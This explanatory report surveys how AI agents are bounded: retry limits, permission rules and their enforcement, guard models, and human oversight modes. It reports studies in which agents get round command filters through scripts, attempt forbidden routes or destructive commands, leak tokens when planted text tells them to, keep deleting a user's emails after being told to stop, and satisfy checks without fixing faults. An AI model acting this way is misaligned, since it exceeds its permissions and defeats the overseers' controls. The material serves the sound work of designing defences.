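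This makes late attempts more dangerous. For example, an agent with the same 10% average success rate and the same check might succeed half the time on one task in five and never on the rest. One attempt still releases a good result 9% of the time and a bad one 9% of the time, but five attempts release a good result 17% of the time and a bad one 35% of the time. By the fifth attempt, most of the solvable tasks already have a released result, so that attempt releases about nine bad results for every good one.

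Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same effect in real programming exercises. They gave each correct release a value of 1 and each faulty release a penalty between 0 and 8. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For weak models, it could be zero when the penalty exceeded 1. The models are from 2024 or earlier, but the argument applies to any agent whose hardest tasks need the most attempts.

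The check can also make attempts dependent on each other. If a check always gives the same verdict on the same result, resubmitting a rejected result adds no risk. But if the harness tells the agent why a result failed, the agent may learn to satisfy the check without fixing the fault, and later bad results will then pass more than 10% of the time. Some checks pass or fail partly by chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that rerunning such a check until it passes selects for lucky passes. It accepts reruns after a fault in the test environment, provided that a record shows the result and the check stayed the same. Reruns of the check therefore need their own limit.

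### When repeated revision adds faults

The derivation assumes that later attempts are as good as the first, but revision can make work worse. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs in which static analysers and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program in four separate chains of ten rounds, which produced 400 samples. The chains used the same four kinds of request that Chen and colleagues used. After every round, the researchers looked for vulnerabilities with analysers and by hand.

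The average number of vulnerabilities per program was 2.1 in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. The abstract reports a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but the results section does not break that figure down. Feature requests led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities, speed requests to 124, vague requests to 67 and security requests to 38. In one chain, the model removed bounds checks in the first round to make memory handling faster, and by the seventh round it had built a custom memory system with several serious flaws. Some of the increase probably came from the programs becoming more complex, since each 10% rise in complexity was associated with 14.3% more vulnerabilities.

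Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three consecutive rounds between human reviews, but they did not test this rule. Their statistical tests found a difference between rounds one to three and rounds eight to ten but none between neighbouring rounds, so the data show a gradual rise with no sudden change at round three. The programs had already acquired about two vulnerabilities each in the first rounds, which the rule would allow to run without review. A check after every round might have caught them.

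The experiment had no success condition either, so the model had to change each program ten times whether or not anything was wrong with it. An ordinary refinement loop ends when a result passes. Chen and colleagues also saw security worsen in chains of forced revisions, so the finding doesn't depend on one set of programs. But both studies describe a loop that a sensible deployer would not run.

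GPT-4o is also an old model. According to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), newer models write safer code, but every model family still produces code that passes functional tests and fails security tests. Current models may add faults more slowly, but they probably still add some.

### When revision helps

Revision has a better record when each round has a specific target. *KubeGuard* (Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that tightens the settings of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running microservices like the shop's. The tool compares the network connections the settings allow with those in the logs, and recommends removing any that the logs don't show. In the first round, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, made mostly correct changes but found only 38.5% of those needed. The researchers then fed its output back in for further rounds.

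They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's changes that were right) and recall (the share of needed changes it made). A perfect score is 1.

| Round | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.889 | 0.385 | 0.504 |
| 3 | 0.862 | 0.593 | 0.673 |
| 5 | 0.787 | 0.633 | 0.682 |

All three measures fell in the fourth round, when the model removed some legitimate rules. F1 recovered in the fifth but ended only 0.009 above round three, and precision had dropped by 0.075. In a live shop, a wrongly removed rule could cut checkout off from the payment program, so round three looks like the better place to stop. A stronger model would have helped more than more rounds, since GPT-4o scored 0.961 in a single pass.

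Other security research also suggests that a clear target matters. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026) found that repeated prompting added protection in areas that earlier versions had neglected, such as how a program manages login sessions. In *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a limited number of repair rounds helped most when the fault was in one file. Across a whole project, later rounds often dealt with side effects of earlier repairs.

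How many turns are useful also depends on the type of task. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, asked four models to improve their answers over 12 turns, with 50 tasks each in coding, mathematics and scientific ideas. In coding, the two stronger models did best at the first turn, when Claude Sonnet 4 passed up to 90% of tasks, but their pass rates often fell close to zero by the fourth. In mathematics, Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2%, and most new correct solutions appeared in turns eight to twelve. Asking the model to elaborate on each step worked best.

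The collapse in code probably overstates the danger for ordinary agents, because after the first turn each model received only its last answer and an instruction to improve it. Without the original task, it could easily break one of the requirements. When the model revises against tests, as in *TDD-Agent* (2026), code keeps improving for longer, and gains level off around rounds six and seven. *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) found an earlier plateau on image tasks. Success rose from about 62% on the first attempt to 70% on the second and 75% on the third, but only to 79% by the fifth.

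A deployer can find the plateau in records of past work. *CIPHER* (2026), a system for data analysis, allows three rounds of repair for each step because in earlier runs at least 99% of steps had succeeded by the second retry. Success meant only that the code ran without an error, so a plateau in correct answers could come earlier or later.

### Leaving the decision to the agent

Models differ widely in whether they stop revising on their own. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. Each model drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. Stroganov ran each model nine times, normally with a cap of 20 rounds.

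For five of the models, Stroganov also checked whether the adopted changes were improvements. Each model answered a test question under the old and new prompts, then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. A choice counted only if the model made it again with the answers in reverse order.

| Model | Runs the model ended itself | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No clear difference |
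|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 rounds, and the model still did not stop. Its explanations described major advances, but its changes to the prompts mostly swapped one adjective for another. Even for the Claude models, most of the gains came from the first version. Of their six later changes, two were better, two were worse and two made no clear difference. The samples are small, the models judged themselves, and rewriting a system prompt has no external test of success. Still, a deployer can't assume that an agent will detect when its revisions have stopped helping.

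Coding agents have tests, but they tend to keep working after passing them. Yang and colleagues studied about 6,000 runs of eight open models on real software faults. In a simple harness, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed, and these commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In at least 80% of those runs, it then submitted the code it had at that first pass. When the researchers asked it at the first pass whether to submit, it chose to in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, although the code was already correct in most of the cases where it continued.

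A fixed rule that ended the run once the agent's tests had passed twice on the same code did better. On 386 new runs, it cut the cost by 22.8% and the success rate by 1.0 percentage point, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a drop of more than two points. The agent's tests are also an imperfect check, since hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs in which the agent's tests passed.

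To explain why the rule costs more in some systems than in others, Yang and colleagues split the loss into three factors:

loss in success rate = *r* × *u* × *δ*

Here *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops early, and *u* is the share of those in which the agent would later have changed its code. The last factor, *δ*, is the share of those changes that would have fixed the code minus the share that would have broken it. In a more elaborate harness, stopping early lowered the same model's success rate by 2.8 points instead of 0.3, mainly because *u* was 40% instead of 10%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *δ* was negative, so stopping early raised the success rate by 0.9 points. A deployer can get *r* and *u* from ordinary logs and needs labelled results only for *δ*.

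With perfect hindsight, stopping runs at the right time could have cut Qwen's costs in the simple harness by 75%. Nearly half of that saving would have come from abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeeded, and the rest from stopping the others once they had finished. No rule that Yang and colleagues tested could identify the unsuccessful runs early, so the no-progress condition is still the least developed part of the loop.

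### What current coding agents gain from more attempts

Extra attempts still help the newest agents considerably. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, chains of 20 successive requests for changes to a code repository. Depending on the model, they completed 38% to 67% of the chains on the first attempt and 60% to 84% within eight attempts. Of the 44 chains that no model completed on its first attempt, 19 were still not completed by any model after eight.

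In these figures, a chain counts as complete if any attempt succeeded. A deployer gets the full benefit only if the quality check can identify the successful attempt, so the figures are an upper limit on what retries achieve in practice.

*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on writing formal proofs about programs. The grader accepted 72.6% of single attempts, and the agent solved 90.3% of the tasks within four attempts. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, four attempts would have solved 99.4% (1 − 0.274⁴), so some tasks were much harder than others. A kit of reusable guidance raised these success rates to 83.9% and 97.8% and roughly halved the number of turns. As in the robot experiments, better instructions reduced the need for retries.

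### Limits on turns, money and time

A tight limit can stop an agent that is working normally. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the model Kimi K3 on five software tasks with a cap of 60 turns, which cut off 112 runs. Smékal then repeated those runs with a cap of 120 turns, and 108 succeeded. The lower cap disproportionately affected runs with brief task descriptions, because they needed more turns. A deployer might have blamed the agent for failures that the cap caused.

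Whether an agent can see its budget can also matter. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) allowed agents 120 commands, $5 and 40 minutes. Agents tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing until the researchers added a running count of commands to each tool output. The harness in *CodeClash* (2025) displays both turns and spending, with limits of 30 turns and $1 per round. Some models often ran out of turns, but almost none reached the spending limit, so raising that limit would have made little difference.

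Smékal also offers a way to set a spending limit. The method runs a new task once, at an average cost of 11 cents, and uses cost patterns from the other four tasks to predict the new task's average cost under other descriptions and levels of reasoning effort. The typical error was 36%, and multiplying the prediction by 1.9 covered the true average in 90% of those settings. A hard cap needs to be somewhat higher than that, because costs typically varied by a factor of about 1.34 between identical runs. For the shop's repair agent, the time limit probably matters more than the model's fees, because customers face a slow checkout for as long as the agent keeps trying.

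## Policy constraints: actions an agent may never take or must have authorised

A policy constraint applies whatever the score, so the shop's harness blocks a deletion even if it would bring all ten health checks back to normal. A deployer could instead subtract a penalty from the score for each forbidden action, but then a good enough result could offset the penalty. With a penalty of 0.2 for deletion, a repair that wiped the order history and passed all ten checks would score 0.8 and meet the shop's threshold. The shop's rule on changing live data allows exceptions, but only an engineer can grant them.

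### The main forms of constraint

A deny list blocks the actions it lists and permits all others, like the line `forbidden: [delete]` in the shop's configuration. An allow list permits only the actions it lists. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives a household robot a list of things it may pour liquid on, such as houseplants, and the system stops the robot from pouring water on a laptop because laptops aren't on the list. If whoever writes the list forgets an action, the agent can take it under a deny list but not under an allow list.

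Developers can restrict an agent to a fixed set of actions instead of letting it write free-form commands. Bindschaedler's repair agent, for example, had to choose from seven predefined actions. If no action in such a set deletes a database table, the agent cannot request a deletion.

Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its task needs. In a hospital example from *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a diagnostic agent can read patient records but can't alter them or issue prescriptions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this protection should last as agents become more capable, because no agent can misuse a credential that nobody issued. Most existing systems grant far more permissions than their tasks need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis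 in which accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. Tight permissions also get in the way of work, since an agent that only needs to read code for one task may need to change it for the next.

A limit on amounts or targets allows an action only with certain values. For example, a customer-service agent might be free to refund up to $100. Bindschaedler's cap of 30 programs per repair is a limit on targets.

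A machine-readable rule can combine several conditions and prescribe a response. One rule in *AgentSpec* applies before every bank transfer and requires the user to confirm it unless the recipient is a verified family member. Deployers can combine all these forms and use different rules in a sandbox and in the live shop.

### How software evaluates a rule

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a rule system in enough detail to follow a decision from start to finish. A simplified policy for the shop might look like this:

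```
forbid  restart      when program = "order-database"
allow   restart      when program = anything
allow   add_servers  when count <= 5
```

For each tool call, the software goes through the same steps:

1. It collects the rules for the requested tool.
2. It tries the forbid rules first. If the call meets the conditions of one, the software blocks it.
3. It then tries the allow rules. If the call meets the conditions of one, the call goes ahead unchanged.
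4. If no rule applies, the software blocks the call.

A request to restart the catalogue therefore goes ahead. A request to restart the order database matches both restart rules, but the software blocks it because forbid rules take priority. A request for 20 servers matches no rule, so the software blocks that too. By default, the software sends the agent a message that explains the refusal and tells it to try another way. The deployer can set the software to end the run or ask the user instead.

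Policies can also be layered. The software applies the company's policy first and uses the policy for the current task only if the company's rules leave the call undecided. A task-specific rule therefore can't permit something the company has forbidden.

Writing a separate policy for every task would take too long, so a language model drafts one from the user's request and revises it as the agent gathers more information. Text planted in an email could lead the model to loosen the rules, so a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares each revision with the current policy. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect automatically, but any that would permit a new call need approval.

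Shi and colleagues tested the system against hidden instructions of this kind, using GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on one benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, while the agent remained about as useful. The researchers assumed a careless user who approved every expansion, so the protection came from the drafted policies, not the approval step. The tests measured resistance to attackers, so they provide less evidence about harmful mistakes an agent makes by itself, and none about harm done through calls the task needs.

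*AGENTSAFE* describes a similar design, in which rules written as code allow or deny each tool call and the riskiest actions go to a person. It also suggests demanding targets, such as halting unauthorised access to patient records within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. Khan and colleagues present a plan for validating the framework but report no results.

### Rules in the instructions and rules in software

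Many deployers write their rules in a text file that the agent reads before it starts work. The model may follow these rules, but nothing forces it to. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 5 of 14 policy layers in commercial products relied on the model to follow written rules. Rules written by users generally ended up as text, while developers could write rules that software enforces.

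Turning the text into enforceable rules is difficult. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 policies. About 17% concerned reasoning or style, which software outside the model can't check. Of the remaining 1,127, only 26.4% contained everything a program would need to enforce them. To enforce "run the tests before committing", for example, the software needs the command that runs the project's tests and a record of whether the agent has changed any code since they last passed.

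Enforcement can also fail if the checks are in the wrong place. Suppose a rule blocks the command that commits code, which records a change in the project's history. The agent can write a script containing that command and then run it. A filter that examines each tool call detects only a request to run a script. Zheng, Wu and colleagues therefore put their checks in the operating system, which every program has to go through to open a file or start another program.

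They compared five arrangements on 190 recorded runs covering 38 rules. In 114 runs the agent broke a rule, and in 76 it complied.

| Enforcement | Violations put right, of 114 | Compliant runs wrongly blocked, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| A second model judges each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns matched against each tool call | 38 | 28 |
| Data tracked from one tool call to the next | 41 | 24 |
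| Operating-system checks, no explanation | 27 | 1 |
| Operating-system checks, with explanation | 86 | 18 |

The operating-system checks detected about three-quarters of violations with or without explanations. The agent went on to comply in 31.4% of the detected cases after a bare refusal, but in 97.7% when the refusal came with an explanation of which rule it had broken and how to comply. The comparison favours *ActPlane* somewhat, because its developers designed the benchmark to include indirect violations that filters on tool calls can't detect. The comparison also has no condition in which the agent had only written instructions.

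### A test of a rules file against a gate

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to make that comparison with four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Each worked under three conditions: no rules file, a 278-word rules file, and a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rules. Dhuri turned off the products' own permission prompts and registered the hypotheses and analysis before the run.

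The main part of the study used 20 small programming projects, although three of the agents were assigned or completed only about 12. Dhuri wrote hidden tests for each project and compared 56 matched pairs of results with and without the rules file. The agents produced no real bugs of the kinds Dhuri looked for under any condition, so the rules file had none to prevent. But Codex CLI's score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

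The drop came from two rules that conflicted on these tasks. One required the agent to do exactly what the task asked, and the other required a special key on any operation that a caller might repeat. Codex CLI added the key where the task hadn't asked for it, and the hidden tests failed. Its reading was defensible, since the file also required the strictest interpretation. The same written rule produced different behaviour in different agents.

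In the second part, three agents faced four kinds of boundary, with 15 runs per arm at each. At three of the boundaries, a gate (a simple filter with a list of forbidden requests) could sit between the agent and a mock online service. The table gives the number of runs in which an agent tried to cross a boundary.

| Boundary | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service refuses, but a forbidden older route would work | 1 (gate on) | 0 (gate on) | 1 (no gate) |
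| A destructive command would get round an expired credential | 0 (gate on) | 1 (gate on) | 3 (no gate) |
| Planted text tells the agent to send its access token elsewhere | 2 (gate on) | 1 (gate on) | 3 (no gate) |
| A project file recommends an invented software package | 0 (no gate) | 0 (no gate) | 1 (no gate) |

With the gate on, agents made forbidden requests in 5 of 90 runs, all by OpenCode, and the gate blocked all 11 requests. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service refused them in three of those runs.

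The study can't show whether the rules file made crossings less likely. Dhuri had planned to run the first two arms both with and without the gate, but an error in the run script kept the gate on throughout at the three boundaries that had one. The paper reports no verdict on any of its boundary hypotheses, because 15 runs per arm was below the registered minimum of 20. There were three attempts without the file and two with it, too few to show a difference. One result hints that the file mattered. In all five of its runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found. With the file, the token never reached the service, and the gate blocked the one attempt to use it.

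Dhuri concludes that the file acted as advice, and the mixed responses to the conflicting rules support this. The boundary results show that the gate worked on requests that someone had listed in advance, but they don't show that the advice failed. Dhuri acknowledges that these results don't cover boundaries that nobody can list beforehand.

### The same operation can be allowed or forbidden

Listing forbidden actions is especially hard when permission depends on more than the action itself. A $75 refund is permitted if a manager has authorised the agent to refund up to $100, but forbidden once the manager withdraws that authority. The tool call is identical in both cases, so a rule based only on the operation and the amount must give the wrong result in one of them.

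Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, built a test around such cases. Each scenario places the same operation in four contexts, two that make it lawful and two that make it forbidden. Three security experts labelled the contexts independently and agreed on 186 of 200. The 40 scenarios in the test set gave 80 lawful and 80 forbidden inputs, so a guard that always allowed or always blocked would be right half the time.

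The researchers tested eight guards, most of them models that read the policy and the evidence before deciding. If a guard gave no usable answer, the system blocked the operation.

| Guard | Forbidden operations let through, of 80 | Lawful operations let through, of 80 | No usable answer, of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 |
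| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

Qwen3Guard, the control, looks for harmful content and doesn't take a custom policy, so it allowed almost everything. The two models with perfect scores differed on a harder test of 1,215 requests under formal access policies. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1% of these, but Safeguard was right on only 84.2% because it refused many lawful requests.

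Counting only the forbidden operations that a guard stops can make a broken guard look safe. In one experiment, researchers required Qwen3.5-9B to give structured reasons for its decisions. It let no forbidden operations through, but it allowed only 10 of the 80 lawful ones because 125 of its 160 answers were unusable. When the researchers forced its output into a valid format, it allowed 71 lawful operations and still no forbidden ones.

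The correct answers in the harder test came from ordinary policy software, which computes them from recorded facts such as who owns a document. If a deployer can record the relevant permissions as data, that software can make the decision without a guard model. A guard model is more useful when the authority exists only in emails or written agreements.

### Rules that are too broad or too narrow

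A broad rule blocks useful work as well as harmful actions. With the rules in *AgentSpec*, the household robot carried out none of the tested hazardous instructions, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The drop is small, though Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards they then tested, and a robot in a real home would meet hazards that nobody had described.

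Adding another check can block many lawful requests while preventing few wrongful approvals. In the test with 1,215 requests, Jing and colleagues required both Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard to approve each one. The second guard removed the only wrongful approval but also rejected 171 lawful requests that the first had allowed. They warn that users who meet repeated false refusals may switch the guard off or grant wider permissions, leaving less protection than before.

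Applying every check to every task is also expensive. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) tested a system on 537 tasks from a live business platform. A gateway checked permissions and targets for all tool calls, but other models reviewed only the riskier tasks. Giving every task the full set of reviews raised the average cost from $0.041 to $0.098 and nearly doubled the time. Task success was 85.2% with full reviews and 88.9% when the reviews depended on risk. The paper attributes the difference to timeouts and needless interruptions, although a gap of that size could be chance.

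Constraints don't always reduce task success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small fixed checks on tool calls can raise it by stopping the agent from making a wrong change that would leave the task impossible to finish. However, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) measured policy gates on a customer-service benchmark and found no significant effect. Deployers therefore have to measure how much legitimate work the constraints block as well as how much harm they prevent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring both, along with delay and the burden on users, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria for doing so.

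Narrow rules miss actions that the people or models writing them didn't foresee. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the household robot, 95.56% of the actions flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. In the *ActPlane* tests, the rules failed to correct 28 of 114 violations. A model then revised each rule once after seeing the case that the rule had missed, and the new rules corrected 26 of the 28. This is encouraging for faults that a deployer can undo, but revising a rule afterwards is too late for an irreversible action.

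### Harm from permitted steps

Even accurate rules can fail if they are applied to one action at a time. A support agent may need to read customer records and send emails, but it could combine these actions to leak data by emailing the records to a stranger. Similarly, a limit of $100 per refund doesn't stop an agent from making fifty refunds of $100, so the deployer also needs a limit on the total.

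Rules that cover a sequence of actions can address this. In *Sapien* (2026), the policy describes permitted sequences of tool calls, and the software allows a new call only if it and the calls so far could begin one of those sequences. *VIGIL* (2026) also judges the whole run, so a rule can require one step before another or forbid data from reaching a certain place. *ActPlane* attaches labels to data. A program that reads a file of passwords acquires a label, and so does any file the program then writes. A rule can block every program with that label from connecting to the internet.

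Rules that rely on labels also become too broad over a long session. *ActPlane* never removes a label by default, because the software can't detect whether a program has stopped using what it read. More and more files and programs therefore acquire labels, until the rules block harmless work. Starting a fresh process clears the inherited labels, but the agent then has to continue its work in that process.

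Sequence rules must also be checked against the whole sequence, including steps taken by different agents. If one agent can read customer records and another can send emails, neither can leak the records alone, but they could do it together if the first passed the records to the second. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore proposes examining permissions across all of an organisation's agents before deployment, to find combinations that need an approval step or narrower access.

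## Human oversight modes: what people approve and when

An approval rule works only if a person answers the agent's request for approval. The oversight mode determines how much of the agent's work that person sees before it takes effect.

### The modes

| Mode | What the person does | In the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Answers before each action | An engineer clears each log search and each restart |
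| Approve a plan | Reads the intended steps before the agent starts | An engineer agrees to a restart of the payment program followed by a test of checkout |
| Approve at checkpoints | Answers at points fixed in advance | The agent pauses after the diagnosis and before closing the incident |
| Approve flagged cases | Answers when a rule, a program or the agent marks an action as risky or doubtful | The agent pauses before changing live data |
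| Watch and interrupt | Follows the work and can stop it | An engineer watches the repairs on a screen |
| Review afterwards | Reads the results or logs | An engineer checks the night's repairs in the morning |
| None | Nothing, unless a fault comes to light | The agent repairs the shop and nobody looks |

Most deployments mix these modes. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, treats autonomy as a setting that can differ by task and tool. The shop's configuration, for example, requires approval for changes to live data but not for restarts.

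Approval of a plan covers only the steps in it. In the running example, an engineer who had approved a plan to restart the payment program would not have known about the later change to the order database. The harness therefore has to stop the agent when it departs from the plan. Otherwise, the approval does little to limit what the agent does.

Watching an agent helps only if the person can react before the damage is done, and deleting a database table can take less than a second. Reviewing afterwards is also too late if the action is irreversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends steering agents towards drafts, dry runs and recycle bins, which let a later reviewer undo what the agent did.

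A yes-or-no prompt also prevents the person from using some of what they know. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's service for building agents offers a second kind of approval that lets the person change the details of an action or add context before it runs. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, has different oversight modes depending on the stakes. It asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

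Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the six modes Claude Code currently has. In manual mode, the user must approve most edits, commands and network access. Another mode allows file edits without approval, and plan mode lets the agent explore before it changes anything. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. The remaining two modes need nobody present. One blocks every action that would have caused a prompt, and the other allows almost everything and is meant only for isolated machines. A rule that forbids an action applies in all six modes.

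*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) points out that some checkpoints exist only because an instruction asks for them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes such a checkpoint failing. A safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. She nominally had both approval and interruption as controls, but the software enforced neither.

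Every approval also delays the agent and takes up the reviewer's time. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic studied its own staff and found that agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person to reply. It also estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop if the agent can't act without their approval, and on the loop if the agent acts by itself while they supervise and can stop it. A person who hears about the action only afterwards, or not at all, is out of the loop. These terms apply to one kind of action at a time, so the shop's engineer can be in the loop for database changes and on the loop for restarts.

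This distinction is older than AI agents. Research on automation has long used a scale that runs from machines that only suggest an action, to machines that act unless a person vetoes it, to machines that act and then inform the person. The middle case is easy to confuse with approval, but it has a different result when nobody answers. If the engineer is asleep, an agent that needs approval leaves checkout broken, while an agent that allows a veto makes a repair nobody has reviewed.

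Research on automation explains why a nominal supervisor may not be supervising. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) draws on two findings from this research. Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and novices stop checking a system that is usually right. Bainbridge observed four decades ago that reliable automation leaves people with only the rare and difficult cases, which they face with little recent practice.

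### Assigning a maximum level to each action

Feng and colleagues define their five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer. Ghanem's five levels are similar, but Ghanem adds a rule for choosing between them. The rule covers actions in software security and considers five properties:

- how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong;
- whether anyone can undo it, and how quickly;
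- whether there is time for a competent person to review it;
- whether an independent check exists;
- whether an attacker could influence the information behind it.

| Level | Arrangement | When Ghanem allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The agent acts, and people hear afterwards or not at all | Undoing is automatic and fast, harm would be low, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence |
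| 3 | The agent acts within limits set in advance, and a person can stop it and audits a sample | The action is reversible or independently checkable and can't wait for review, or it misses only one condition for level 4 |
| 2 | A person approves each action | Harm would be high or undoing is hard, and there is time for an informed review |
| 1 | The agent advises, and a person decides and acts | No good independent check exists, and either harm would be high or attackers have influence |
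| 0 | A person does the work | No condition stated |

In the shop, merging duplicate alerts could run at level 4, since a wrong merge is harmless and easy to reverse. Restarting a program that others depend on could do more harm, so it fails one condition for level 4 and drops to level 3. Correcting the live order database belongs at level 2, because a wrong correction could send goods to the wrong customers. Deciding whether a burst of odd orders is fraud belongs at level 1, since fraudsters shape the evidence. People always make some decisions, including changes to the agent's limits, so the agent could never remove `delete` from its own list of forbidden actions.

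A check is independent if it doesn't share the agent's blind spots. Ghanem measures this with *ρ*, the share of the agent's own faults that the checker misses divided by the share it misses among faults from another source. A value of 1 means that the two fail independently. If a checker misses 30% of the agent's faulty repairs but only 10% of the faults that engineers planted, *ρ* is 3 and the check is less useful than its general record suggests. A second model from the same family as the agent may have a high *ρ*, whereas a fixed test isn't related to the agent in this way.

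The rule is unclear about actions that are urgent, checkable and irreversible. Taken literally, the conditions for level 3 allow such an action, but Ghanem defines level 3 as covering reversible actions. Elsewhere, Ghanem says that an action outside the limits must wait for approval or, if it can't wait, be unavailable to the agent. That reading is safer, but it means accepting some outages. Deployers also have to decide what counts as high harm or fast reversal. Ghanem argues for the scheme but reports no experiment on whether it reduces harm.

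### AutoResearchClaw: seven modes compared

The most direct comparison of oversight modes comes from automated research. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a system of agents that takes a research idea through 23 stages, from reading the literature to running experiments and writing a paper. They ran it on ten machine learning topics under seven modes. Each finished paper was scored for quality from 1 to 10, and 5 or more counted as accepted.

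| Mode | Where human input came in | Finished papers, of 10 | Accepted | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 25% (2) | 4.03 |
| Gate-Only | Three checkpoints: literature, experiment design, final quality | 10 | 50% (5) | 5.03 |
| Pre-Experiment | Three early stages | 8 | 37.5% (3) | 4.28 |
| Post-Experiment | Three late stages | 6 | 50% (3) | 5.08 |
| CoPilot | The same three early and three late stages | 8 | 87.5% (7) | 7.27 |
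| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 42.9% (3) | 4.86 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 50% (5) | 5.19 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a few well-placed interventions work better than either full autonomy or approval at every step. The best support for this is that CoPilot, which combines early and late input, raised the mean score by 3.24 over full autonomy, while early input alone raised it by 0.25 and late input alone by 1.05.

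They explain this by the different faults that early and late input correct. Early input made experiments feasible. On one topic, it cut a design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60, which the system had time to run. Late input kept the paper's claims within what the experiments had measured, but it couldn't supply missing evidence. Of the 13 runs across all modes that ended without a valid paper, 11 stopped at the drafting stage, which produces no draft when there are no usable measurements.

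Early input helped on another topic, comparing ways of testing a model on small samples. With no human input, the system planned eight methods, and all eight returned zero. It logged a warning that the conditions were identical but still wrote the paper, which scored 4. In CoPilot mode, it received instructions to check that the methods gave different results and would finish in time. The resulting paper compared nine procedures with real differences between them and scored 8.

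#### Doubts about the comparison

Ten topics are too few for precise rates. If the papers are treated as independent, a gap as wide as CoPilot's 7 of 8 against Step-by-Step's 5 of 10 would appear by chance about one time in seven. The percentages also leave out unfinished papers, which favors the modes with the most unfinished runs. Out of all ten topics, CoPilot produced seven accepted papers and Step-by-Step five. The scores are somewhat stronger evidence, since CoPilot beat Step-by-Step by 2.16 points on the topics where both finished.

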